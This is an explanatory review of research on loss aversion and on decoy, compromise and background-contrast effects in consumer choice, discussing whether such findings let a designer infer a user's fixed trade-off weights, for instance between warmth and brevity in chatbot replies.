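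Almost 94% of the estimates of λ that Brown and colleagues collected were above 1, so loss aversion is common in this literature. But 83% of the studies used money as the reward, and they left out studies of the gap between buying and selling prices because most had not set out to estimate λ. The study features they recorded, such as the type of participant or reward, explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates.

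### People who count gains for more than losses

About half of the studies in that collection recruited participants from universities. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed representative samples totalling 3,000 Americans and paid them according to their choices. Their method starts with a guess about a person's λ and general attitude to risk, updates it after every answer and uses it to choose the next question. The initial guess assumed considerable loss aversion. Some questions involve only gains, which helps to separate loss aversion from a general dislike of risk.

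Even so, only about half of the respondents were loss averse. The others were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave gains more weight than losses (λ below 1). The loss-tolerant share was 57%, 47% and 55% in three rounds of measurement, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% in similar surveys of students.

The difference is visible in the answers to one question, without any model. 60% of the general public accepted a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12, compared with 28% of students. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 experts to predict these figures. The experts predicted 31% for students, which was nearly right, but only 30% for the public.

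The result does not simply reflect a taste for gambling, since only 39% of the public preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. The result also held when Chapman and colleagues removed the people most likely to have been inattentive. People may take more risks when a study limits what they can lose, but a model based on that idea fitted the choices very poorly.

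Earlier surveys could easily have missed loss-tolerant people. One survey offered 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so nobody could show much loss tolerance. Chapman and colleagues also found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in shares, which suggests that the measure reflects something real about them.

### From coin tosses to toy cars

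Steerable models require trade-offs between outcomes that are certain, so a λ measured with gambles is useful only if it also applies to riskless choices. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2021), in *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, studied 660 customers of a German car manufacturer, of whom 360 did both riskless and risky tasks. In the riskless task, participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell a toy car if they owned it and the highest price they would pay for it if they didn't. An envelope opened at the end determined whether they were a seller or a buyer. In the risky task, they decided whether to accept each of six coin tosses. The possible gain was always €6, and the possible loss varied from €2 to €7.

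The median ratio of selling to buying price was 1.73, and the median λ for the coin tosses was 1.33. People who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean that people ranked in the same order on both).

Gächter and colleagues treat the price ratio as a measure of λ and conclude that loss aversion is stronger without risk. This conclusion depends on whether buyers experience the money they pay as a loss. If they do, the ratio is λ², and 1.73 implies a λ of about 1.3, almost the same as for the coin tosses. If they feel little loss, as the mug experiment suggested, λ for the toy car is close to 1.73, which is higher than for the coin tosses.

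The correlation is also disputed. Gächter and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chapman and others that used a lottery as the item for sale and found no correlation. Zeif and Yechiam suspect that the format helped produce the correlation, because both tasks presented an ordered list of amounts and some people may have looked for the best bargain on each. When they put the gambles in random order and made the losses range equally far above and below the gain, the correlation was weak. Owners still asked for more than buyers offered, even when the gambles showed no loss aversion. If a system measured a user's λ with coin tosses, there would therefore be little assurance that the same λ applied to warmth and brevity.

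### Inertia as a rival explanation

Gal and Rucker challenged the whole idea of loss aversion in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018). They argue that people often keep what they have because they need a reason to act, not because giving it up would hurt. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) reviews their evidence. In one experiment, Gal asked people to imagine swapping a coin for an equivalent one minted in another city. They preferred to keep the first coin, although they would lose nothing by swapping.

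Collins doesn't find this convincing, because even a pointless swap takes some effort, and in other research five cents was enough to get people to trade identical goods. He gives more weight to an experiment by Gal and Rucker with real pens and chocolate bars. Owners tended to keep what they had, as usual, when asked whether they wanted to exchange it. But when they had to choose between the two items, they were about as likely to choose a given item whichever one they had started with.

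A supporter of loss aversion can reply that being asked to choose afresh changes the reference point, so owners no longer see the pen as theirs. Collins mentions this possibility but calls such ad hoc stories one of the least satisfactory parts of prospect theory. The two-jobs problem is a better reply, because inertia could not explain the choices people made in it.

In their response to Gal and Rucker, Simonson and Kivetz defend loss aversion as an effect that appears in some circumstances and not in others. Gal and Rucker also argue for a contextual view, in which losses sometimes matter more than gains and sometimes don't, so the two sides are closer than the title of Gal and Rucker's article suggests.

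Inertia would also be a problem for someone trying to learn weights, but a different one. Loss aversion makes people resist a change in proportion to what they give up, whereas inertia makes them resist any change at all. A chatbot could largely avoid bias from inertia by showing two replies and making the user pick one. But if the cause is loss aversion, a user who is used to long replies may still see the shorter reply as a loss of warmth.

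### Do small losses count for more?

Losing a little warmth in a chatbot's reply is a minor loss, so it matters whether loss aversion exists at small stakes. Small stakes also matter for theory. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, point out that losses can count for more than gains without any reference point, because each extra euro is worth less than the one before. Suppose the utility of wealth is its square root. For someone who owns €100, losing all of it reduces utility 2.4 times as much as winning another €100 raises it. For someone who owns €1,000, the ratio for the same bet is only 1.05. The utility function is curved but stays the same, and as Samuelson's lunchtime bet illustrated, such preferences can't explain why people refuse small bets.

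Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann defended loss aversion in 2020 with very large samples, in which it appeared even for losses of a few euros. Zeif and Yechiam replicated the result but argued that the questions had produced it. One task offered four bets, each with a possible gain of $100 and a possible loss of $10, $25, $50 or $100. There were five possible scores for λ, from 0 for someone who accepted every bet to 10 for someone who refused them all. The five scores average 3.47, so a person whose score was picked from them at random would, on average, look extremely loss averse.

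They also found that the order of the bets affected λ. In a task with a gain of €6, average λ was 1.59 when the losses rose steadily and 1.32 when the same bets came in random order. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, they used random order and balanced the losses around the gain. Loss aversion disappeared for small amounts. It was very weak when losses averaged $40 (λ of 1.16) and clear at amounts such as $100 (1.54).

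In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) reply that accepting an even bet doesn't prove that λ is 1. A person with a λ of 1.25 can be indifferent to the bet if they weight a 50% chance of winning at 0.5 and a 50% chance of losing at only 0.4. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used a longer procedure that separates λ from these weights and from curvature. Among 266 students, λ was between 1.25 and 1.45, and it hardly differed between bets with a starting gain of €10 and bets 200 times as large. All the bets were hypothetical, however, so this doesn't settle how people behave when they can lose real money. If people are loss averse at small stakes, λ is probably well below 2.

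### Experienced traders

The economist John List ran field experiments, published in 2003 and 2004, with people who trade at sports-card shows for a living or as a serious hobby. He found that people with more trading experience were less reluctant to part with an item they had just received. The students in the mug experiment had far less practice than these traders, with only four rounds.

Two explanations are consistent with loss aversion. More loss-averse people may give up trading, so the veterans who remain would be less loss averse. Or, if expectations set the reference point, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, a dealer who expects to sell an item doesn't experience the sale as a loss. Under the second explanation, the same dealer could still be loss averse about something they expected to keep.

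Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, offer a third explanation, that traders have experienced a different mix of gains and losses. This follows from decision by sampling, a theory that people judge an amount by how it ranks among others they remember. In everyday life, small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments in. A $20 payment therefore ranks higher among payments than a $20 receipt does among receipts, and feels larger.

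### Changing λ by changing the list

If people judge amounts by their rank, experimenters should be able to change λ by choosing which bets to show. A well-known brain-imaging study offered gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and found a median λ of 1.93. A $10 loss and a $20 gain each rank about halfway up their range, so people should treat them as equal, which gives a λ of 2 without any special dislike of losses.

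Walasek and Stewart randomly assigned 358 people to lists with different ranges of gains and losses. When gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, the median λ was 1.79. When both had the same range, it was 1.00 or 1.02. When losses went up to $40 and gains only up to $20, it was 0.88. Across their four experiments, the medians ran from 0.81 to 2.28.

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, pointed out that the groups had judged different bets, so the estimates of λ were not comparable. When André and de Langhe analysed only the bets that every group had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

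Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, conceded the point about λ but showed that the groups accepted the shared bets at very different rates, in the direction their theory predicted. In the first session of a replication by Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), reported in *Losing my loss aversion*, people accepted bets with equal gains and losses 30% of the time if the rest of their list had larger gains than losses, and 66% of the time if the rest had larger losses than gains.

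These rates can't show whether the lists changed people's sensitivity to losses or just their readiness to accept any bet. André and de Langhe replied in *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data* (2021) that researchers should fix a flawed experiment rather than defend it. Spektor, Kellen and colleagues used a better design in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts* (2024). People chose between two options instead of accepting or rejecting one, and the same people went through more than one context. The context still shifted loss aversion, though somewhat inconsistently.

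### Correcting weights for loss aversion

A designer who measures the exchange rate a user demands when giving something up, then divides it by a standard λ of 2, may get a worse estimate of the user's weights. The correction works for a user who is used to warm replies, cares equally about warmth and brevity, and has a λ of 2. A loss-tolerant user with the same habits and preferences but a λ of 0.5 will ask for only half a point of brevity per point of warmth. The designer would then infer warmth/brevity weights of 33/67 without the correction and 20/80 with it, which is further from the true 50/50. In proportional terms, the correction makes the estimate worse for anyone whose λ is below √2, or about 1.4. The median λ of the car customers in the coin tosses was 1.33, which is below that threshold.

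The designer also cannot guess a user's λ from their background. Gächter and colleagues found less loss aversion among more educated people, Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability, and Zeif and Yechiam found no relationship between loss aversion and education.

Measuring each user's λ separately would help only if the result held for other choices. Spektor and colleagues found that individual differences were fairly stable even when the context shifted the overall level of λ. But when Rakow and colleagues tested people on two different days with different lists, the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.30. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart split a large set of choices at random and found that a person's rank on λ in one half barely predicted their rank in the other. At best, a system might learn that one user is more loss averse than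 another, but not what value of λ to divide by.

Experimenters got λ to fall to 1 by changing the other bets on the list. Those bets gave no information about the even bets, whose amounts and odds people could see. A context-free utility function can't explain why most people refuse a bet on one list and accept it on another, whatever value of λ it includes. So these experiments don't support fixed weights, even though a starting point has no effect on trade-offs if losses and gains count equally.

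## How do the other options on offer change people's trade-offs?

Which bets people accept can depend on the other bets on the list, and their choices between products can likewise depend on what else is for sale. In the 1980s, marketing researchers found that adding a third product could change which of two others people preferred, even when hardly anyone wanted the third. This would not happen if people gave each feature of a product a fixed weight.

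### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and types of photographic film. Each option had two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The higher-rated beer cost 80 cents more for 20 extra points, so the choice depended on whether a point of quality was worth 4 cents.

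Some students also saw a decoy, a third option clearly inferior to one of the first two but not to the other. The table shows several places where a third beer could go. Huber and colleagues used the first three, and the last two are invented for comparison.

| Third beer | How it compares with the first two | Beer that should gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Costs the same as the $1.80 beer but is worse | $1.80 |
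| $2.20, quality 50 | As good as the $1.80 beer but costs more | $1.80 |
| $3.00, quality 70 | As good as the $2.60 beer but costs more | $2.60 |
| $3.40, quality 90 | Better than both and costs more | $2.60, now in the middle |
| $1.00, quality 30 | Worse than both and costs less | $1.80, now in the middle |

Adding a decoy raised the share of the target, the option it was meant to help, by 9.2 percentage points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. Later studies have not always reproduced this decoy effect, and even in the original experiment the target gained in only 18 of 24 comparisons. The share choosing one of the two beers rose from 43% to 63% with one decoy and fell to 35% with another.

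The decoy's effect depended on which attribute it was worse on. A decoy that was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, like the $1.80 beer with a quality of 40, added about 13 points. A decoy that was worse on the target's stronger attribute, like the $2.20 beer, added only 4. This may be because a very bad beer widens the range of quality, which makes the 20-point quality gap between the first two beers look smaller. If so, a decoy with a quality of 30 should have worked better than one with a quality of 40, but Huber and colleagues found that extending the range further made no difference.

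Huber and colleagues also asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. In 69 cases, a student switched from the target to its competitor once the decoy was gone, and in 40 cases a student switched the other way. Much of the switching was therefore ordinary inconsistency, and the target's share was only three percentage points higher with the decoy than without it. The researchers suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

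Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found larger shifts between groups. When students chose between a $1.90 beer with a quality of 65 and a $2.80 beer with a quality of 75, 31% took the cheaper one. That share was 43% with a decoy for the cheaper beer and 19% with a decoy for the better beer. Anyone who takes the cheaper beer apparently values a point of quality at less than 9 cents. The share of students who seem to value quality so little was therefore more than twice as high with the first decoy as with the second.

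### Regularity and mixed tastes

Regularity is the condition that adding an option never raises the share of people who choose an existing one. If x is an option in a choice set A, and A is part of a larger set B, then P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B), where P(x; A) is the probability of choosing x from A. Most mathematical models of choice require it. Huber and colleagues quote the psychologist Duncan Luce, who wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet contradicted.

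Regularity matters because the relative shares of two options can shift without anyone changing how they trade price against quality. Suppose 100 shoppers choose between the $1.80 and $2.60 beers, and 60 take the cheaper one. The shop then adds the $3.40 beer, and 25 of the 40 people who had chosen the $2.60 beer switch to it, so the three beers now have 60, 15 and 25 buyers. Among people who still buy one of the original beers, the cheaper one's share has risen from 60% to 80%, but nobody has changed their mind about those two beers. The shoppers had different tastes, and the new beer appealed to those who cared most about quality.

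Differences in shoppers' tastes cannot explain a breach of regularity. If each shopper has a fixed ranking and buys the best beer available, then when a new beer is added they will either switch to it or stay with their earlier choice. Neither original beer can gain buyers, because nobody switches from one original beer to the other. This holds for any mix of rankings, but researchers who compare two different groups also have to show that the rise in an original beer's share is too large to be chance.

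In the shopping example, the new product draws buyers mainly from the product most like it, which is called the similarity effect. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) lists the similarity, decoy and compromise effects as the three central findings on how added options change choices. The similarity effect is the easiest of the three to reconcile with fixed preferences, and it works against the other two.

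### The compromise effect

Simonson predicted that an option would become more popular when an added alternative made it the middle one. To test this, he described two television sets to students, one costing $350 with a picture quality of 85 and the other $299 with a quality of 80. Some students also saw a $503 set with a quality of 100, and others a $146 set with a quality of 65. The $299 set got 48% of the choices when it was in the middle and 23% when it was the cheapest. Across 11 products in five categories, being in the middle raised a product's share by 17.5 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for nine of them.

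The compromise effect doesn't necessarily violate regularity, because the added option attracts some buyers of its own, so showing that the effect conflicts with fixed preferences takes another step. Someone who won't pay 80 cents to go from a quality of 50 to 70 is unlikely to pay $1.60 to go from 50 to 90. A new beer at $3.40 should therefore take more of its buyers from the $2.60 beer than from the $1.80 one, and the $2.60 beer's share should fall relative to the $1.80 beer's. Simonson and Tversky call this prediction the betweenness inequality and say that it follows from fixed values under very plausible conditions. In the compromise effect, the $2.60 beer's share rises relative to the $1.80 beer's instead.

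A linear weighted sum makes a stronger prediction. The beers at $1.80, $2.60 and $3.40 lie on a straight line, where each extra point of quality costs 4 cents. People should choose the $3.40 beer if they value a point at more than 4 cents and the $1.80 beer if they value it at less. Only people who value a point at exactly 4 cents, and so are indifferent among all three, might choose the $2.60 beer. If many people choose it, curved preferences could be the reason, but they don't explain why its advantage over the $1.80 beer depends on whether the $3.40 beer is available.

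Simonson kept people from moving to the added option by marking it as unavailable. Everyone could choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. With only these two on the page, 57% took the 12-hour battery. When the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, 66% took the 12-hour one. When the unavailable battery was a 16-hour one with a 6% risk, only 40% did. The available batteries were always the same, so if the groups were alike, the unavailable battery must have changed some people's preference between them.

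He also had the students rate the importance of each attribute from 0 to 10 before they chose. He used these ratings as weights in a linear weighted sum, and the totals helped to predict what people chose. A product's position among the options also mattered. For students who expected their answers to remain confidential, his estimates imply that being in the middle multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 1.9, compared with another product that had the same total. Being the target of a decoy multiplied them by about 3.2. The crudeness of importance ratings is unlikely to explain the result, because the version of the questionnaire determined which product was in the middle.

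Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure how much each attribute matters look for a reason to choose an option. The reason can be that it beats another option or that it is a compromise between the others. To test this, he told half of the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. This increased the effect of the decoys by about 17 points but the compromise effect by only 2.6 points, which was not significant. His explanation therefore fits the decoy results better than the compromise results.

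Which options people avoid as extreme also depends on how many others are on offer. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that larger choice sets led consumers to choose objectively more extreme options. When several options are near the top of a range, the second-highest no longer looks extreme.

### Ovens, cameras and cassette recorders

To make the choices more like real purchases than choices between beers described by two numbers, Simonson and Tversky used pictures and descriptions from a shopping catalogue. In one experiment, participants studied five microwave ovens and then chose among some of them. After a 35% discount on each, a small Emerson cost about $71 and a larger Panasonic cost about $117. When these were the only two options, 43% of participants chose the Panasonic. Other participants could also choose a still larger Panasonic, which cost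 about $180 after a 10% discount. Among them, 13% chose the largest model, and the share choosing the $117 model rose to 60%.

This violates regularity. New information doesn't seem to explain the effect, because the people who chose between two ovens had already seen the third. However, each group had only 60 people, and the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The experiment also doesn't isolate the decoy effect. Simonson and Tversky chose the third oven as a poor deal, but adding it also made the $117 model the middle one in size and price.

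They also tested a decoy with real rewards. Participants chose between $6 and a pen, and a tenth of them got what they chose. When the only pen was an elegant Cross, 36% chose it. When an unattractive pen was also available, 46% chose the Cross and 2% chose the other pen. This is weak evidence by itself, since a gap of that size could fairly easily be due to chance.

The compromise effect was clearer with cameras. Participants split evenly between a $170 Minolta and a $240 one. When a $470 model was added, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The $170 camera lost more than half its share, even though the $470 model should have competed mainly with the $240 one. Simonson and Tversky got the same result when participants reviewed five cameras before choosing.

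Loss aversion can explain the compromise effect, the tendency to favour a middle option, if people use the other options as reference points. Among three cameras, the middle one is slightly worse than the cheapest on price and slightly worse than the top one on quality. The cheapest and top cameras each have a small disadvantage compared with the middle one and a large disadvantage compared with each other. If disadvantages count for more than advantages, this favours the middle camera.

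The same explanation can also account for a lopsided result when people are more averse to disadvantages on one attribute than on another. When people chose between a $40 cassette recorder and a $150 one, 51% took the $40 model. When Simonson and Tversky added a $65 recorder, the share of the $40 model fell to 9%, while the share of the $150 model fell only from 49% to 43%. They call this pattern polarization and found it in several choices that traded quality against price. People seemed to mind having the worst quality on offer much more than paying the highest price. This resembles the mug experiment, where buyers hardly seemed to experience the money they spent as a loss.

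Simonson and Tversky also give the example of Williams-Sonoma, a retailer that sold a bread-baking appliance for $275 and later added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger one, but sales of the $275 model almost doubled. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

They expect such effects to be weak when people have well-established preferences, such as a brand they always buy. Even where the effects are strong, they may not be mistakes. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, show that these effects can benefit a person whose estimates of value are noisy. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a theory in which shoppers use the range of products to infer what other people want.

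### Background contrast

Options can influence a choice even when they are no longer available. In background contrast, the exchange rates people met in earlier choices shift the rate they accept in a later one. Simonson and Tversky demonstrated this with gifts that combined cash and coupons. Each coupon could be exchanged for a book or a compact disc at local shops, and one participant, picked at random, would receive a gift they had chosen.

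Each participant first made three choices between combinations of cash and coupons. For about half the participants, an extra coupon cost $5 in these choices, as in $62 with seven coupons or $57 with eight. For the rest, it cost $15, as in $82 with one coupon or $67 with two. Everyone then made the same two final choices, in which an extra coupon cost $10. One was between $47 with five coupons and $37 with six, and the other was between $77 with two coupons and $67 with three.

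Someone whose final choice is the extra $10 values another coupon at $10 or less, and someone who chooses the coupon values it at $10 or more. If we count cash in units of $10, a person who puts equal weights on cash and coupons is indifferent between $10 and another coupon. Taking the cash therefore implies a weight on coupons of at most 0.5, and taking the coupon implies a weight of at least 0.5.

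| Final choice, at $10 per coupon | Implied weight on coupons | After coupons at $5 | After coupons at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cash | 0.5 or less | 73% | 47% |
| More coupons | 0.5 or more | 27% | 53% |

The percentages are averages over the two final choices. To an observer who saw only these choices, the typical person in one group would seem to care more about cash and the typical person in the other slightly more about coupons.

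To estimate how far apart the weights are, the observer has to assume how much people differ in the value they place on a coupon. Suppose these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4. The median would then be about $7.50 after the cheap coupons and $10.30 after the expensive ones, which implies weights on coupons of 0.43 and 0.51. If people differ more, the gap between the medians is larger.

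Fixed weights can't produce this result, except through chance differences between the groups. A person who values a coupon at $12 should buy it at $5 or $10 and refuse it at $15, whatever order the prices come in. People's actual choices look more like bargain hunting, where $10 seems high after coupons at $5 and low after coupons at $15.

Simonson and Tversky ran the same experiment with computers that differed in memory and price. In the final choices, an extra kilobyte of memory cost $2. Of the people who had earlier seen memory at $4 per kilobyte, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen it at $0.50. The effect was larger than with the gifts, but Simonson and Tversky point out that people may have been learning about prices. Someone who has seen memory at $0.50 per kilobyte can reasonably conclude that $2 is a bad deal.

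This defence hardly works for the gifts. A coupon buys the same book whatever it cost in an earlier question, and the earlier prices are not ones a participant could find in a market. Simonson and Tversky ask why a person who is only just willing to give up $10 for a book coupon should change their mind after seeing other gifts.

Even one earlier choice can change how people make a trade-off. In another experiment, participants chose between a computer with 640K of memory for $1,000 and one with 720K for $1,200. Of those who had just made one choice in which memory was cheap, 40% took the larger computer, compared with 80% of those who had just made one in which memory was very expensive.

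### A model of both effects

Simonson and Tversky sketched a rule that can explain background contrast, in which a person's exchange rate is a weighted average of their prior rate and the average rate among the options they are considering. Suppose the earlier gifts get a weight of 20%. Someone with a prior rate of $10 per coupon then acts on a rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = $9 after the cheap coupons and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = $11 after the expensive ones. At a price of $10, this person takes the cash in the first case and the coupon in the second. The earlier prices change the final choice of anyone whose prior rate is between $8.75 and $11.25. The two groups differed by 26 points, so about a quarter of the participants would have to fall in that range for a 20% weight to explain the result.

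In *Context-Dependent Preferences*, Tversky and Simonson (1993) combined changing weights with comparisons among the current options. For an option x with two attributes, the value is:

V(x) = β₁v₁(x₁) + β₂v₂(x₂) + θ × (the sum of R(x, y) over every other option y)

The first two terms form a weighted sum. v₁(x₁) is the value of the option's level on attribute 1, and β₁ is that attribute's weight, which depends on the background. The last term adds the comparisons, and θ (theta) sets how much they matter. If θ is zero and the background never changes the weights, the model reduces to an ordinary weighted sum.

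The relative advantage of x over y, R(x, y), is A / (A + D), where A is the sum of x's advantages over y and D is the sum of its disadvantages. It is 1 if x has no disadvantages and 0 if x has no advantages. Loss aversion adds a penalty to D that grows faster than the disadvantage itself.

Suppose a person values a point of quality at 4 cents, so that the $1.80, $2.60 and $3.40 beers have the same weighted sum. Suppose also that one step is 20 points of quality or 80 cents. An advantage counts 1 for one step and 2 for two steps, while a disadvantage counts 2 for one step and 6 for two steps.

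With only two neighbouring beers on offer, each is one step better on one attribute and one step worse on the other. Each has a relative advantage of 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33, so the person is still indifferent. With all three on offer, the middle beer scores 0.33 against each of the others, or 0.67 in total. The $1.80 beer scores 0.33 against the middle beer but only 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25 against the $3.40 beer, or 0.58 in total. The $3.40 beer also totals 0.58, so the person now prefers the middle beer.

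In this formula, the preference for the middle beer comes from the extra penalty on large disadvantages. If loss aversion were constant, with every disadvantage counting exactly double, each comparison would give 0.33 and all three beers would tie. The extra penalty conflicts with the diminishing sensitivity of prospect theory but fits the preference for mixtures that Chung, Glimcher and Tymula found even for losses. A formula that instead subtracted doubled disadvantages from advantages would favour the middle beer even with constant loss aversion, scoring it −2 and each of the others −3.

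The same calculation produces the decoy effect. Suppose the shop sells the $1.80 beer, the $2.60 beer, and a decoy that costs $1.80 and has a quality of 40. The $1.80 beer has no disadvantage compared with the decoy, so it scores 1 against it. The $2.60 beer is one and a half steps better than the decoy but one step more expensive, so it scores 1.5 / (1.5 + 2) = 0.43. The two beers score the same against each other, so the $1.80 beer's higher score against the decoy means the person now prefers it.

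We can reproduce the result with the cassette recorders by applying the extra penalty to quality but not to price. If the recorders are one step apart, adding the middle one then raises the most expensive recorder's comparison total by 0.5 and the cheapest one's by only 0.33. Howes and colleagues note that in later models of how people deliberate, people still compare each option with the others.

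The β's in the model are still a weight vector if we scale them to sum to one, but the vector changes with the options a person has seen before. The comparison term is harder to express as weights, because an option's total changes when we add another option to the choice set. A designer who shows a user two replies at a time avoids decoys and compromises, since both need a third option. But each pair is part of the background for the next one, so the order of the questions can still affect the weights the designer infers.

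## Do decoy and compromise effects hold up?

Most decoy experiments describe each option with a pair of numbers, such as the price and quality rating of a beer. In 2014, the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two articles arguing that the decoy effect largely disappears when people see or taste the options instead. If they are right, people's trade-offs may be steadier in ordinary life than the laboratory evidence suggests.

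### Numbers, pictures and tastes

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) report 38 studies, some of which changed only how the options looked. In one, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Some could also choose a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When people read the odds as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they saw the odds as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 34% to 35%.

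A similar pair of tests used two televisions, one costing $350 with a picture quality of 5.5 out of 10 and the other costing $503 with a quality of 8. The decoy cost $339 and had a quality of 3.5. With numerical ratings, adding the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $350 set from 33% to 57%. With sample images instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, although chance could explain that fall. The researchers then repeated the study with about 4,000 web users and adjusted for random answers. They again found a decoy effect with numerical ratings, but with images they found neither a decoy effect nor a reversal.

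The table shows how Frederick and colleagues sum up their results.

| How people learned about the options | Comparisons | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for every attribute | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or otherwise conveyed without numbers | 27 | 0 |

The 27 comparisons in the last row included jelly beans, hotel rooms and films. In the one significant reversal, adding a third bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" made Volvic spring water less popular relative to its competitor, Penta Water.

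Five of the 27 were attempts to repeat published experiments with fairly lifelike options, and all five failed. Two of those experiments came from Simonson and Tversky's 1992 article. Another matches an example from Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy raised its target's share from 32% to 84% among his business students.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce a decoy effect with 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power if the effect were robust. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

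### What a decoy needs in order to work

Huber, Payne and Puto, who had reported the effect in 1982, replied that a decoy works only under certain conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) summarises these conditions. The effect weakens if people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, can't easily tell that the decoy is inferior, differ in how they weight the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

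The last condition may explain the bottled water, since a disgusting label could put people off spring water in general. But the reply doesn't work well for the gambles. Only one person chose the decoy with numbers and one with wheels, so people could evidently see it was inferior. Without the decoy, people were closer to an even split with wheels than with numbers, so the wheels didn't create a stronger prior preference either. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett later found an effect of precisely zero for choices between films, in a study that met all of the conditions, according to Rath and colleagues.

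Rath and colleagues propose a further condition, that the decoy must clearly lose to the target but not to the competitor. Suppose people must pick the largest of three rectangles. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. Someone who compares the sides one at a time sees that the target beats the decoy, because it is equally wide and taller, while the competitor is taller than the decoy but narrower. Someone who compares areas gets 50 for both the target and the competitor, and 40 for the decoy. Both then beat the decoy equally clearly, so the decoy gives the target no advantage over the competitor.

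To test this, they designed star shapes for which people reliably saw that the target beat the decoy but had more trouble comparing the decoy with the competitor. They measured this in pairs first rather than inferring it from the decoy effect it was meant to explain. The stars produced a decoy effect even in a triangular arrangement, where earlier researchers had found a reversal with rectangles. When they used rectangles in the same arrangement, they found no effect on average.

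These were judgments of size, not preferences, but the same reasoning applies to a person with settled weights. If a point of quality is worth 4 cents to you, a $1.80 beer with a quality of 40 is 40 cents worse than both a $1.80 beer with a quality of 50 and a $2.60 beer with a quality of 70, so it gives you no reason to favour either of them. A decoy should mainly influence people who compare one attribute at a time, perhaps because they have no settled weights.

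### Relative and absolute shares

How often the effects appear also depends on whether researchers measure relative or absolute share. An option's relative share is its share of the choices that went to the two original options, while its absolute share is its share of all choices, including those that went to the added option. A change in relative share violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only a rise in absolute share violates regularity.

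Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations. The decoy, compromise and similarity effects were robust when measured by relative share, but the decoy and compromise effects were weak when measured by absolute share.

This matters little for the compromise effect, which need not violate regularity, but it is more damaging to the decoy effect, which became famous for violating it. Careless responses can also raise relative share slightly. Suppose 100 people split evenly between a target and a competitor. If a decoy is added and five people who would have chosen the competitor carelessly click the decoy instead, the target's relative share rises from 50% to 53%, although no more people chose the target. When Frederick and colleagues test for a decoy effect, they guard against this by counting decoy choices as competitor choices.

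Cai and Pleskac add that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one specific way, and that the effects depend on the arrangement. The pooled result may therefore not apply to other sets of options.

Some researchers also calculated relative share incorrectly. Many recent experiments never show the two main options alone. Participants see them once with a third option that should help car A and once with a third option that should help car B. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, give an example in which a person makes these choices:

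| | Third car should help A | Third car should help B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose car A | 30 | 15 |
| Chose car B | 20 | 10 |
| A's relative share | 60% | 60% |

The third car makes no difference, because A's share relative to B is the same in both sets. But the usual method pools the choices of whichever car the third car was expected to help, which gives 30 + 10 = 40 out of 75, or 53%, and wrongly suggests a compromise effect. This happens because the person chose A or B less often in the second set, so pooling gives that set less weight. Averaging the two sets' figures, 60% and 40%, gives the correct answer of 50%, which means no effect.

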